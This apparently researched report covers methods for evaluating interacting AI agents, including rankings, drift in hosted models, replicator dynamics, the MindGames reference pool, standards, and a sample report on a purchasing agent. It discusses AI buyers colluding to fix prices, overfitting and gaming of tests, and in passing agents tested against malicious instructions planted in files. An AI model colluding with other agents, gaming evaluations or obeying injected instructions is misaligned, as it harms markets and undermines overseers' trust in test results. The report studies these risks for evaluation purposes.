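RLGaming came third overall but had the highest rating of the three in Codenames. STARS came second because of its rating in the prisoner's dilemma, where the scoring rule made the ranking weak evidence about cooperation. Readers can recalculate the averages without that game only because the ratings were reported separately. Without the prisoner's dilemma, RLGaming averages 29.0 and STARS 27.7, so they swap places.

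### Strength is not safety

All these rankings measure how well an agent pursues its own payoff, but a safety evaluator wants to know how often it causes harm and how bad the harm can get. In the purchasing market, buyers who fix prices earn more, so a ranking by earnings would favor them. α-Rank could also rank a price-fixing group first, because no company would gain by switching to another agent.

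The evaluator could instead rank agents by how rarely they fix prices, but a ranking only compares agents with one another. If every agent fixed prices twice as often next year, the ranking would stay the same, so a company that uses one of these agents needs to know the actual rate.

Removing the effect of copies can also be a mistake. If three of every five agents in use are scissors, rock will win 75% of its games against the others, as its average of 0.75 predicts. Nash averaging gives 0.5 because it is designed to ignore how common each agent is. Ignoring copies makes sense when they are an accident of who entered the test, but an estimate of how often harm occurs should weight each counterpart by how often users will meet it.

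Suppose an evaluator tests two purchasing agents, P and Q, and records the share of markets that end in price fixing:

| Counterparts | Private channel | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the tested agent | No | 4% | 10% |
| Copies of the tested agent | Yes | 60% | 14% |
| Other models | No | 2% | 10% |
| Other models | Yes | 6% | 14% |

A vote among the four settings favors P, which has the lower rate in three of them. Q has the lower simple average, at 12% compared with 18% for P. If one market in ten has a private channel and half of all markets consist of copies, the expected rates are about 6% for P and 10% for Q, so P looks safer again. Q has the lower worst-case rate, at 14% compared with 60% for P.

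A regulator concerned about total harm might choose P and then ban private channels. A company that cannot prevent its agents from communicating might choose Q. Both decisions depend on the 60% figure, which neither a ranking nor an average shows.

Tables also have a drawback, because each cell needs enough runs to support its own estimate. Someone comparing many agents may still need a single number. The weights behind that number should match the decision it will inform, and publishing them with the table lets readers apply their own. Weights based on current use will need revision as companies change models.

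The MindGames organizers took this approach in the offline test they designed for future agents. The test reports the TrueSkill rating separately for each game, along with total reward, the win rate with a 95% interval, the win rate in each role, and counts of errors by the agent and its opponents. These figures measure success at games, but an evaluator could add the rate of a harmful behavior to a similar table.

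Rankings can also help an evaluator choose counterparts. Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging to select three of their ten soccer teams, then scored new agents by their goal difference against those three. Among the new agents, the one with the highest Elo did not do best against the selected teams. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents they had trained together were less varied than the three teams, which came from different training methods.

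## Keeping results valid as the agents change

A test result describes the agents as they were when the evaluator ran them. Someone who relies on it a year later may be dealing with a population whose members, behavior or proportions have changed (a non-stationary population). Four kinds of change matter, and repeating the same test detects only some of them.

| What changes | Example in the purchasing market | Does repeating the same test detect it? |
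|---|---|---|
| The model | A vendor updates or withdraws the model behind an agent | Yes, if the test calls the service that customers use |
| Tools and instructions | A company lets its buyer send messages to other buyers | Only if the test uses the company's current setup |
| What the agents have learned | A buyer remembers how its rivals bid last month | Only if the agents start the test with a similar history |
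| The proportions of agents | Companies switch to whichever agent saves them the most | No, because each agent still behaves as it did before |

### Hosted models that change without notice

Most agents use a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine providers disclose about changes to such models. A provider can replace the model or change the safety filters, the standing instructions or the rules that route requests among several models, all without changing the name that customers use. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases.

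All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. Six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, so repeating a test might breach a contract. Abraham and Bucknall relied on public documents and ordinary access, so their findings cover what outsiders can check, not what providers know internally.

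When a developer withdraws a model, evaluators may be unable to repeat experiments that used it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. Evaluators who still needed the model to interact with other agents had to look beyond Anthropic's service.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often hosted models change. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for a single token (a word or part of a word), along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only shifts far outside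 an endpoint's usual variation.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

A result about a group of agents can become outdated when any one member changes. If four agents use separate endpoints, and each endpoint changes independently at the average rate, the group will average about 3.4 changes a year. The chance that all four stay the same for three months is e^(−0.86) ≈ 42%. Rates differed widely between providers, so these figures are rough.

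The method costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions every hour. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through a large gateway returned the necessary probabilities. The method also can't show what changed or whether the change affects behavior. None of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed a specific change, although one said it makes changes regularly.

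A model's measured behavior can change greatly in less than two months. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 in long conversations from mid-August and early October 2025. In August, negative behaviors outweighed positive ones by about ten to one. In October, positive behaviors outweighed negative ones by about the same ratio. Different researchers ran the August test, which could explain part of the difference, but ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the provider could redirect the model name used in both tests to an updated version.

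Tools that identify which of several known models is answering may miss drift within a single named model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that these tools check only whether a provider has substituted one model for another.

### Telling a real change from chance

Repeating a test gives somewhat different results even when the agents are identical. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarizes earlier research in which the same model version gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in another. An evaluator should attribute to an update only the disagreement above the rate for an unchanged model.

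*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift for a single system:

D = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. The measure does not detect changes in an answer's content, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

D, the share of paired runs with different outcomes, works badly for groups because their outcomes vary much more by chance. Suppose a group of buyers fixes prices in 30% of runs. If the evaluator pairs each run from the first test with one from the second, 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the pairs will differ even though nothing has changed. If the new rate were 60%, 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54% would differ. Comparing the two rates directly shows the change more clearly, as a rise from 30% to 60% instead of from 42% to 54%.

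### Agents that remember

Evaluators usually start each run with agents that have no history, whereas agents in use may keep records of earlier encounters. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter. It tested six language models in four games in which each player gains by defecting but everyone gains if all cooperate. On its scale, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates.

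In single encounters, the models averaged 7%. When they played repeatedly with the same partners and could see the last three rounds, they averaged 59%. Repeated play gave them a reason to protect a relationship as well as a memory of past rounds. When partners changed every round but could see each other's recent actions, the models averaged 32%. This fell to 23% when they could also see how each partner's earlier partners had behaved toward others.

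With changing partners, the models cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. A test using agents with no history could therefore overstate how well the models would treat partners that have one. An evaluator can check for this by giving the agents records from real use, or by running a long series of encounters and comparing the first with the last. Results based on three rounds of history are weak evidence of how agents will behave after months of it.

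### When successful agents become more common

Even if no agent changes, a population can become more dangerous as successful types spread. Biologists model this with the replicator equation:

change in a type's share = its share × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff)

Under the replicator equation, a type of agent that earns more than average becomes more common, and one that earns less becomes rarer. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the equation to study which of three types of language-model agent would survive long-run competition.

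The hawk–dove game shows how much a correct test can mislead. Two agents want a prize worth 4. If both are peaceful, they share it and get 2 each. If only one is aggressive, it takes all 4 and the other gets nothing. If both are aggressive, they fight, and the winner gains 4 while the other loses 6, so each gets (4 − 6) / 2 = −1 on average.

Let p be the share of aggressive agents. If agents meet at random, the average payoffs are

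aggressive: −1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 5p

peaceful: 0 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 2p

Aggressive agents earn 2 − 3p more than peaceful ones, so the replicator equation becomes

change in p = p(1 − p)(2 − 3p)

The share of aggressive agents, p, rises when it is below two thirds and falls when it is above. A fight requires two aggressive agents, so the share of encounters that end in a fight is p².

| Aggressive agents | Average payoff, aggressive | Average payoff, peaceful | Encounters that are fights |
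|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.4 | 9% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 44% |

An evaluator who tested the population when 10% of agents were aggressive would correctly report fights in 1% of encounters. At the equilibrium, the rate is 44%, and the average payoff has fallen from 1.97 to 0.67. Repeating the tests of each pair would not reveal this change, because two aggressive agents always fight and no other pair does. The evaluator would need to know how common each type had become, and could then calculate the new rate without more tests.

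Selection can also make a population safer. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of their six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics on the payoffs they had measured.

| Arrangement | Average payoff, equal shares | Average payoff after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single encounters | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% | 100% |
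| Contracts that promise payments between players | 80% | 100% |

Under the last three arrangements, models that cooperated with each other earned more and displaced the rest. The models' ranking also changed. When models could use contracts in a game about contributing to a shared fund, Qwen-30B fell from second-best in the equal population to second-worst in the final one. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so their averages are more reliable than the result for any one model.

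Such simulations assume that users switch only among the tested agents and only in response to payoffs. These are strong assumptions. Companies also choose models for their price or because they already use them, new agents may enter, and existing agents may change their behavior. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* avoids part of this problem by not telling agents the market's rules, so that selection works without agents planning around those rules.

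Simulations that replace language models with simple rules can even get the direction of a change wrong. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared an evolutionary model with the pooled results of five language models. As payoffs grew, the evolutionary model moved toward defection, while the language models cooperated more. Both results can be correct, because the evolutionary model describes which rules spread, while the experiment shows how fixed models respond to larger payoff numbers. An evaluator should therefore measure the agents' payoffs at the stakes they will face before simulating which agents will spread.

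### How quickly the MindGames agents changed

The MindGames competition shows how much a population of agents can change within months. Its online ladder ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025, and its final stage from October 24 to November 10.

| Game | Models on the ladder | Models in the final | Games with an error, ladder | Games with an error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 232 | 47 | 16.5% | 8.5% |
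| Codenames | 177 | 52 | 85.4% | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 399 | 55 | 77.9% | 50.3% |

These figures do not show how much individual agents improved. Only agents from qualified teams reached the final, so part of the fall in errors must come from weaker agents dropping out. Tracking the same agents through both stages would separate the two effects. The cause matters little to an evaluator who had used the ladder to predict the final. Either way, a Codenames agent that had won many ladder matches because its opponents gave illegal clues would have won far fewer that way in the final.

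The organizers added their own agents to the ladder to keep games running when few teams were online, and some teams raised their ratings by repeatedly beating the weak ones. For the final, the organizers reset all ratings and mostly matched the teams' agents with each other. In the division without a size limit, they also kept some of their own agents as opponents and held those agents' ratings fixed.

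### Linking one test to the next

The organizers' agents with fixed ratings served as anchors, which are agents that an evaluator includes unchanged in successive tests to separate changes in the tested agents from changes in everything else. ChatGPT-4o was an unplanned anchor in the comparison of ChatGPT-5's August and October results.

Suppose a purchasing agent fixes prices in 30% of its markets one year, and its successor, facing different counterparts, does so in 40% the next year. Over the same period, the rate for an anchor agent, which stays the same, rises from 20% to 35%. The gap between the purchasing agents' rate and the anchor's has shrunk from 10 points to 5, so the rise probably comes from the counterparts rather than the new agent.

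This correction assumes that the new counterparts affect every agent in the same way, which is false when results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent that always plays scissors, first against a pool of scissors players and a year later against a pool of paper players. The agent's average result rises from 0.5 to 1, although the agent has not changed. If the anchor always plays rock, its result falls from 1 to 0. The evaluator would conclude that the pool had become much harder and that the scissors player had improved enormously. Using several anchors that behave differently would expose the problem, because some of their results would rise while others fell.

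An anchor also has to stay the same. A hosted model is a poor choice because its provider may change or withdraw it, even if the model's weights are public. Most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in hosted copies of open-weight models. An open-weight model is a reliable anchor only if the evaluator stores the files and runs them with the same software each time. Scripts are the easiest anchors to preserve, but they may behave too differently from real agents to reveal the changes that matter.

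### The MindGames Reference Set

A reference pool uses a set of counterparts as the anchor. *MINDGAMES* introduces one, the MindGames Reference Set (MG-Ref), which lets developers test new agents against the 2025 competitors without a live server.

MG-Ref contains agents from the small-model division that combined high ratings with few errors. The agents of In2AI, STARS and RLGaming are the opponents in Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames. Secret Mafia uses a different agent from RLGaming, along with agents from Tungsten, Odyssean and Phoebus. A new agent plays 198 games on a fixed schedule:

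| Game | Games | How the schedule divides them | Margin of error at a 50% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 30 | 3 opponents × 2 seats × 5 repeats | ±18 points |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 36 | 3 pairs of opponents × 3 seats × 2 seating orders × 2 repeats | ±16 points |
| Codenames | 36 | 4 roles × 3 teammates × 3 repeats | ±16 points |
| Secret Mafia | 96 | 4 choices of duplicated opponent × 6 seats × 4 repeats | ±10 points |

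Secret Mafia needs six players, but the pool has only four opponents for each new agent, so one opponent fills two places in each game. Fixed seeds give every agent the same seats, roles and order of matches.

The reference agents keep their ratings from the final stage, and only the new agent's rating changes. Otherwise, each new agent that beat a reference agent would lower the reference agent's rating, and later agents would get less credit for the same win. With frozen ratings, two teams can run the test years apart and compare their scores.

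The agents are compared under the same conditions, but the results are still imprecise. If two agents each play 30 games of Colonel Blotto and win about half, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 25 percentage points. The pool also can't distinguish between agents that win every game against it. An agent that wins all 30 games could still have a true loss rate of up to about 10%, and two such agents would look equally good even if one were much stronger.

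In a pool this small, a single opponent can also strongly affect an agent's results. In the final stage, In2AI's agent won 98% of its prisoner's dilemma games and RLGaming's won 2%. In2AI's agent plays in 24 of the 36 scheduled games, so a newcomer's win rate will probably depend mostly on whether it can match that agent.

The organizers selected agents with few errors so that newcomers would have to win by playing well. The selection worked best in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma, where the three reference agents had no recorded errors in 1,061 games, though the prisoner's dilemma software corrects invalid moves automatically. In Codenames, STARS still gave many illegal clues. The organizers warn that a Secret Mafia rating from only five different agents is a local estimate, and they suggest stable live ratings need more than 15 active agents.

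### Comparability and relevance

MG-Ref uses a fixed pool of agents, which keeps scores comparable over time but makes them less relevant. All the agents run on open models from 2025 with fewer than 9 billion parameters, so a good score is weak evidence of how an agent will behave among larger, later models. Replacing the old agents would make the pool more representative, but new scores would no longer be directly comparable with old ones.

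Publishing a pool of opponents creates another problem, because developers can then train their agents against it. In Melting Pot, agents trained on a test scenario often got the best score in it. During MindGames, RLGaming found that its fine-tuned agents had overfitted to particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto. Similarly, a developer who trained an agent against MG-Ref's three opponents could raise its score without making it better against other opponents.

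Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating tests and giving qualified outsiders access to tests that are not public, which they expect to reduce overfitting but not eliminate it. For groups of agents, an evaluator could keep a pool of twelve counterparts and replace four each year. Consecutive tests would then share eight, which can serve as anchors for comparing results. After three years, none of the original counterparts would remain, so comparisons with the first test would have to be linked through the tests in between. If each yearly link adds an independent error of ±5 points, three links add about ±5 × √3 ≈ ±9 points. An evaluator who has stored the old tested agents can avoid this accumulated error by running them against the new pool.

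Evaluators can detect overfitting by hiding some of the counterparts from developers. Suppose earlier agents won about 60% of their games against both the public and the hidden counterparts, and a new agent wins 80% against the public ones but 60% against the hidden ones. Its developer has probably tuned it to the public counterparts. But outsiders can't check whether a hidden pool is fair, and developers may learn about it by submitting agents repeatedly. A hidden pool is also hard to keep secret when the tested agent uses a hosted model, because the model's provider receives every message the hidden counterparts send to the agent.

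I would keep the two purposes separate. A frozen pool works for measuring whether agents have improved since 2025. To estimate the risk a company faces now, the evaluator needs counterparts that resemble those in use, even if next year's estimate requires different ones. For single systems, *RADE* similarly recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of requests and a new one.

### Deciding when to test again

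Testing after every change can require too many runs. In the purchasing market, testing one changed model with every possible set of counterparts would take 66,000 runs. If each of the ten models changed 0.86 times a year on average, that would come to about 570,000 runs a year. The plan with only 12 groups would reduce this to about 31,000.

The evaluator can further reduce retesting by working in stages. A cheap monitor like that of Chauvin and colleagues first detects that something has changed. A few dozen runs then show whether the group's behavior has shifted a lot, and the evaluator repeats the full test only if it has. This approach will miss small shifts and rare failures, so the evaluator still needs to run the full test occasionally, even when the monitor detects no change.

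Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences:

- A large change in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, requires a full evaluation.
- A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts requires updated documentation.
- A change to a component, such as a filter, a tool or the standing instructions, requires disclosure.

The triggers have no definitive thresholds and concern single systems. None would be activated in the hawk–dove example, where the agents stay the same and only their proportions change. An evaluator can add a trigger for that change. If fights are acceptable in up to 5% of encounters, the limit is p² = 0.05, where p is the share of aggressive agents, so the evaluator should act before that share reaches 22%. Learning during use doesn't change any component either, so the evaluator has to schedule tests for it.

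### Monitoring agents in use

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) suggests monitoring signs such as the length of a model's outputs and their similarity to earlier ones. These can reveal a change in one agent, but detecting price fixing or fights requires records from several agents. The market's operator can see all the bids, while a company that uses one purchasing agent sees only its own.

Such records give a quick warning when the behavior is common. If 10% of the agents are aggressive, 1,000 encounters would produce about 10 fights, and if 20% are, about 40. That difference is too large to be chance if the encounters are independent. However, deployment has no control group. Low bids in the purchasing market may result from a fall in demand, so the operator has to compare them with the current competitive price as well as last month's bids. If the bids still look suspicious, an evaluator can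 recreate the market in a test with agents that cannot observe one another.

Monitoring also detects harm only after it has begun. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes checking updates with a compatibility gate, which automatically blocks a new model version until it meets the company's requirements. A purchasing company could include a few mixed markets in that check, but it would need to keep using the old version until the new one passed. A provider that updates a model under the same name may not allow this.

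## What can be standardized, and what a report must state

If two laboratories tested the same purchasing agent today, they would probably choose different counterparts, prompts and market rules. Nobody could then tell whether a difference in their results came from the agent. Other fields solve this problem with measurement standards. The official fuel-consumption test for cars, for example, has four elements that most such standards share:

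- Reference conditions: the laboratory runs the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds at a set temperature.
- Repeatability: the same laboratory gets nearly the same result when it tests the car again.
- Reproducibility: another laboratory, with its own staff and equipment, also gets nearly the same result.
- A stated range of use: the result compares cars over that sequence of speeds, and does not predict how much fuel a driver will need to tow a trailer up a mountain.

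Each element runs into at least one of the obstacles to testing interacting agents.

| Requirement | What stands in the way | What a standard could still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reference conditions | Results depend on the counterparts, and no single set represents every market | A stored pool of counterparts with exact prompts and rules |
| Repeatability | Groups end differently by chance, and hosted models change between tests | A minimum number of runs, and stored model files |
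| Reproducibility | Small differences in wording or in the treatment of invalid moves change the outcome | Shared code and prompts |
| Range of use | Most groups go untested, the population changes, and the baseline differs between markets | A list of the tested groups and an expiry date |

Repeatability and reproducibility need different remedies. Suppose a laboratory estimates a true price-fixing rate of 30% from 40 runs. Chance gives the estimate a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7.2 percentage points. Two such tests in the same laboratory will differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 7.2 ≈ 20 points about 95% of the time. Now suppose that laboratories write their own prompts, which adds a standard deviation of 10 points between them. The two sources of variation combine:

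total standard deviation = √(7.2² + 10²) ≈ 12.3 points

Results from two laboratories can then easily differ by 34 points. Increasing the number of runs from 40 to 400 lowers the limit within one laboratory from 20 points to about 6, but lowers the limit between laboratories only from 34 to about 28. The laboratories have to share their prompts to reduce the second limit further. The 10-point figure is invented and may be too low, since changing the layout of a persona shifted cooperation by 76 points in one experiment.

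### A standard procedure or a standard score

A standard procedure specifies how to choose counterparts, what to count as one observation and what to publish. A standard score also specifies how to interpret the result, for example, that any agent that fixes prices in less than 5% of runs passes.

Scores are much harder to standardize. Suppose a pricing agent passes if the market price stays less than 10% above the competitive level. The patient agent in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues would fail when paired with another patient agent and pass when paired with a frozen Q-learning program. A committee could prescribe one of these counterparts, but a pass would then apply only to markets that contain it.

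Evaluators can follow the same procedure even when the agents and the competitive price differ. A standard could already require them to count each market once, record every unreadable bid, report a 95% interval and include a condition in which the agents cannot observe one another. These rules would not guarantee a good test, because two laboratories can follow the same flawed procedure and get the same wrong answer.

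### What official bodies have done so far

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed official wording on interacting agents. Providers of AI models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter would not normally cover a company that builds a purchasing agent on another company's model.

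The chapter's list of possible sources of risk for providers to consider includes a model's tendency toward "colluding" with other AI systems and toward "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems". Providers must also make their evaluations reproducible and show that the results are valid inside and outside the test. The chapter suggests using large enough samples, repeating tests in different environments and documenting how the test differs from the real world.

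These are sensible requirements for a group test, but the Code lists collusion as a risk without giving a method of testing for it. It does not specify which other agents to test the model with, how many runs to do or what baseline to use. A provider that tested its model only with copies of itself could plausibly claim to have addressed collusion.

Providers must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If each sample covered one run and 5% of runs ended in price fixing, there would be a 77% chance that none of the five showed it. The samples can help officials understand a result, but they still need the count from all runs.

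The rules on updates are better suited to changing populations. A provider has to revise its report if developments "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations". A large change in the mix of agents that companies use could meet that condition even if the provider's own model stayed the same. Providers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

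National AI institutes have gone further in practice, although the agents they tested did not interact with one another. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which official bodies from eight countries and the European Commission sought to improve testing methods rather than compare models. The part on data leaks and fraud used 158 tasks to test two models as agents. Two other models judged the results, and people checked the judgments.

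The institutes defined a pass for each type of task. An agent passed by refusing a harmful request. If the request was harmless but a file contained a malicious instruction, the agent had to ignore the instruction, and it failed if it refused the whole task. The institutes also wrote the tools' responses by hand, because a language model would have produced different responses each time. Removing variation is harder when evaluating groups of agents, because scripted agents don't adapt as real ones do.

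Singapore ran the main tests, and the other participants analyzed the results in their own languages. The main tests therefore could not establish reproducibility, which would require several institutes to run the same test independently. France and South Korea also ran their own variations.

To check the model judges, Seah and colleagues calculated a discrepancy rate:

discrepancy rate = tasks on which the person and the model disagree / tasks that the person could judge

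The discrepancy rate between a judge and human reviewers can be low even when the judge is useless. If people found a data leak in 5% of runs, a judge that never reported a leak would disagree with them on only 5% of runs. A standard should require separate rates for missed failures and false alarms.

People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran another joint test, on data leaks in ordinary use, and warn that human and automated judgments may differ because of differing opinions about a task and its context. An evaluator of the purchasing market can avoid much of this problem by defining price fixing in terms of bids, but deciding whether a private message proposes a cartel would still require judgment.

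ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims for the initiative by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): industry-led standards for agents, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. None of these is a method for testing group behavior. But the work on identity could help evaluators, who need to know which agents took part in a market before they can estimate how common each one is.

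The title of IEEE's *Development of Evaluation Techniques for Multi-Agent Systems* comes closest to this report's subject. IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, is inviting companies, universities and laboratories to join the activity, which aims for "transparent, auditable, and trusted multi-agent systems". It covers teams of agents that work together on unsolved problems in fields such as medicine and climate science. IEEE's description contains no requirements or test method. Even a finished method might not suit agents that compete, such as rival buyers, because the agents in these teams share a goal.

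### The Gradient Institute's four stages

The most practical guidance comes from a 2025 report by Reid and colleagues for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization. They recommend collecting evidence in four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences than the last. The table applies these stages to the purchasing agent.

| Stage | What the evaluator does | Evidence it adds | What it can miss |
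|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs the agents in an invented market | Failure rates and the effect of changing one condition | Effects of real tools, long histories and messy information |
| Sandbox | Connects the agents to realistic software, isolated from the outside world | Whether the behavior persists under realistic constraints | Reactions of real suppliers and rivals |
| Pilot | Lets the agent make a few real purchases under close supervision | Behavior in a real market | Failures that the supervisors prevent |
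| Full deployment | Monitors all purchases | Rare failures and changes over time | Harm that occurs before anyone detects it |

Each stage also tests the conclusions of the one before. Suppose that price fixing occurs in 30% of simulated markets but in none of 50 pilot auctions. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference. Reid and colleagues recommend investigating such discrepancies before moving to the next stage. The simulation may have been unrealistic, or the rivals in the pilot may have differed from the simulated ones. Close supervision may also have hidden a problem that will appear once people stop watching.

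Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the limits of simulation. The factor should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. With a factor of 3, a simulated rate of 2% becomes an expected rate of 6%. The rule does not work when the evaluator observes no failures, because the result is zero whatever the factor. It would be better to multiply the upper end of the confidence interval, which is about 1% after 300 runs without a failure. A factor of 3 then gives an expected rate of about 3%. The factor remains a guess until someone compares simulated rates with real ones, and a small pilot can do this only for common failures.

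The guidance also assumes that one organization controls every agent. In the purchasing market, a company can simulate its rivals' agents but can't enroll them in a pilot. The company that runs the market would have to organize the pilot.

### Standardizing now or waiting

The first reason to adopt common tests early is to make results comparable. Lee measured collusion by the sellers' profits, Keppo and colleagues measured it by the market price, and Anthropic reported whether sellers matched each other's prices. Nobody can combine these results to find out which models collude most.

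Common tests would also save money. If the vendors of all ten purchasing models each ran their own model with every set of counterparts, 300 times per group, they would need 660,000 runs. Many would be duplicates, because a market with four different models would appear in four vendors' tests. Running each of the 715 possible groups 300 times and sharing the results would take 214,500 runs, about a third as many. Tabassi and colleagues point out that the cost of evaluation limits who can do it.

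*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) argues for acting before interacting agents become widespread. It compares agents to ships, which depend on shared navigation rules and tracking systems. The comparison supports standards for identifying agents and recording what they do. It gives weaker support for a behavioral test, because the test has to predict what an agent will do among unfamiliar agents, while a tracking system only reports a ship's position.

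The main argument for waiting is that a poor standard may be worse than none. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz themselves warn that single-agent tests give false assurance about groups. A group test with unrepresentative counterparts could also give false assurance, and an official label would make people trust it more. Reid and colleagues raise a similar concern about benchmarks that miss critical failures but are still used to justify deployment.

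Developers may also optimize for the test, and Tabassi and colleagues warn that competition encourages this. In 2015, for example, US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. Developers can also overfit to a test unintentionally, as RLGaming did in MindGames.

These objections apply mainly to standard scores. A shared procedure without a pass mark gives developers less to optimize for, and a committee can revise it without withdrawing anyone's certificate. Companies might still advertise that they followed the procedure as proof that their agents are safe. Even so, it seems reasonable to standardize procedures and reports now, and to postpone pass marks until someone has shown that test results predict behavior in use.

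A middle course is to set standards for particular settings. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a follow-up by the Gradient Institute for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, distinguishes three situations: one organization controls all the agents, several organizations accept common rules, or no central authority exists. The second includes online marketplaces, auctions and negotiations between a buyer's agent and a supplier's. Participants could make testing a condition of entry, share monitoring data and stop trading automatically when bids look suspicious. The study offers a conceptual framework and a catalogue of risks and controls, so participants would still have to agree on the details of the tests.

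An auction for office supplies would be a good place to start. The operator sets the rules, so an evaluator can calculate the competitive price. The operator also sees every bid and can check later whether agents that did well in the test behaved well in the market. If they did not, the operator can change the test. NIST has taken a similarly narrow approach to deepfakes. Oakland's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* reports that NIST researchers can pit programs that generate deepfakes against programs that detect them, which assesses both and improves the measurements.

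Narrow standards may require many tests for an agent that trades in many markets, because good results in one auction don't show that the agent is safe in another with different rules.

### A one-page report for the purchasing agent

Evaluators can state the limits of their results without waiting for a standard. The following invented report on a purchasing agent, X, shows the minimum a reader would need.

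| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often do markets of four buyers that include X end in price fixing? |
| Tested agent | X, version 3.2, with its default prompt and tools and no memory of earlier markets |
| Definition | Prices count as fixed if winning bids in the last 50 of 200 rounds average at least 10% below the competitive price for four buyers |
| Counterparts | The nine other purchasing models and further copies of X, all with default prompts; an appendix gives exact versions |
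| Groups covered | 40 of the 220 possible groups, drawn at random, with one run per group in each condition |
| Groups omitted | 180; any two particular models other than X had a 13% chance of never appearing together |
| Environment A | Buyers see all past bids but cannot send private messages |
| Environment B | The same, with a private channel |
| Invalid bids | One retry, then no bid for that round; this affected 1% of bids |
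| Result in A | 12 of 40 markets, or 30% (95% interval 18% to 45%) |
| Result in B | 20 of 40 markets, or 50% (95% interval 35% to 65%) |
| Baseline | The same 40 groups in A, with no information about rivals' bids or purchases: 3 of 40, or 8% (95% interval 3% to 20%) |
| Dates | September 14 to 25, 2026 |
| Retesting | All 120 runs if X changes; the groups with a changed counterpart, usually about ten of the 40, if another model changes; a new sample if the market rules change or a new model wins 10% of purchases; otherwise a full retest by December 25, 2026 |

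The test does not support these claims:

- X fixes prices more often than other agents do. The evaluator did not test any other agent in the same way.
- X is safe in the groups that did not fix prices. Each group ran only once per condition, and one clean run is compatible with a true rate as high as 95%.
- Prices are fixed in 30% of real markets that include X. The sample gave every group the same weight, while some groups are probably much more common in use.
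- The buyers agreed to fix prices. Low bids alone do not establish an agreement, and the evaluator did not analyze the private messages in environment B.
- X will behave the same way after months of trading with the same rivals. Every agent began without a history.
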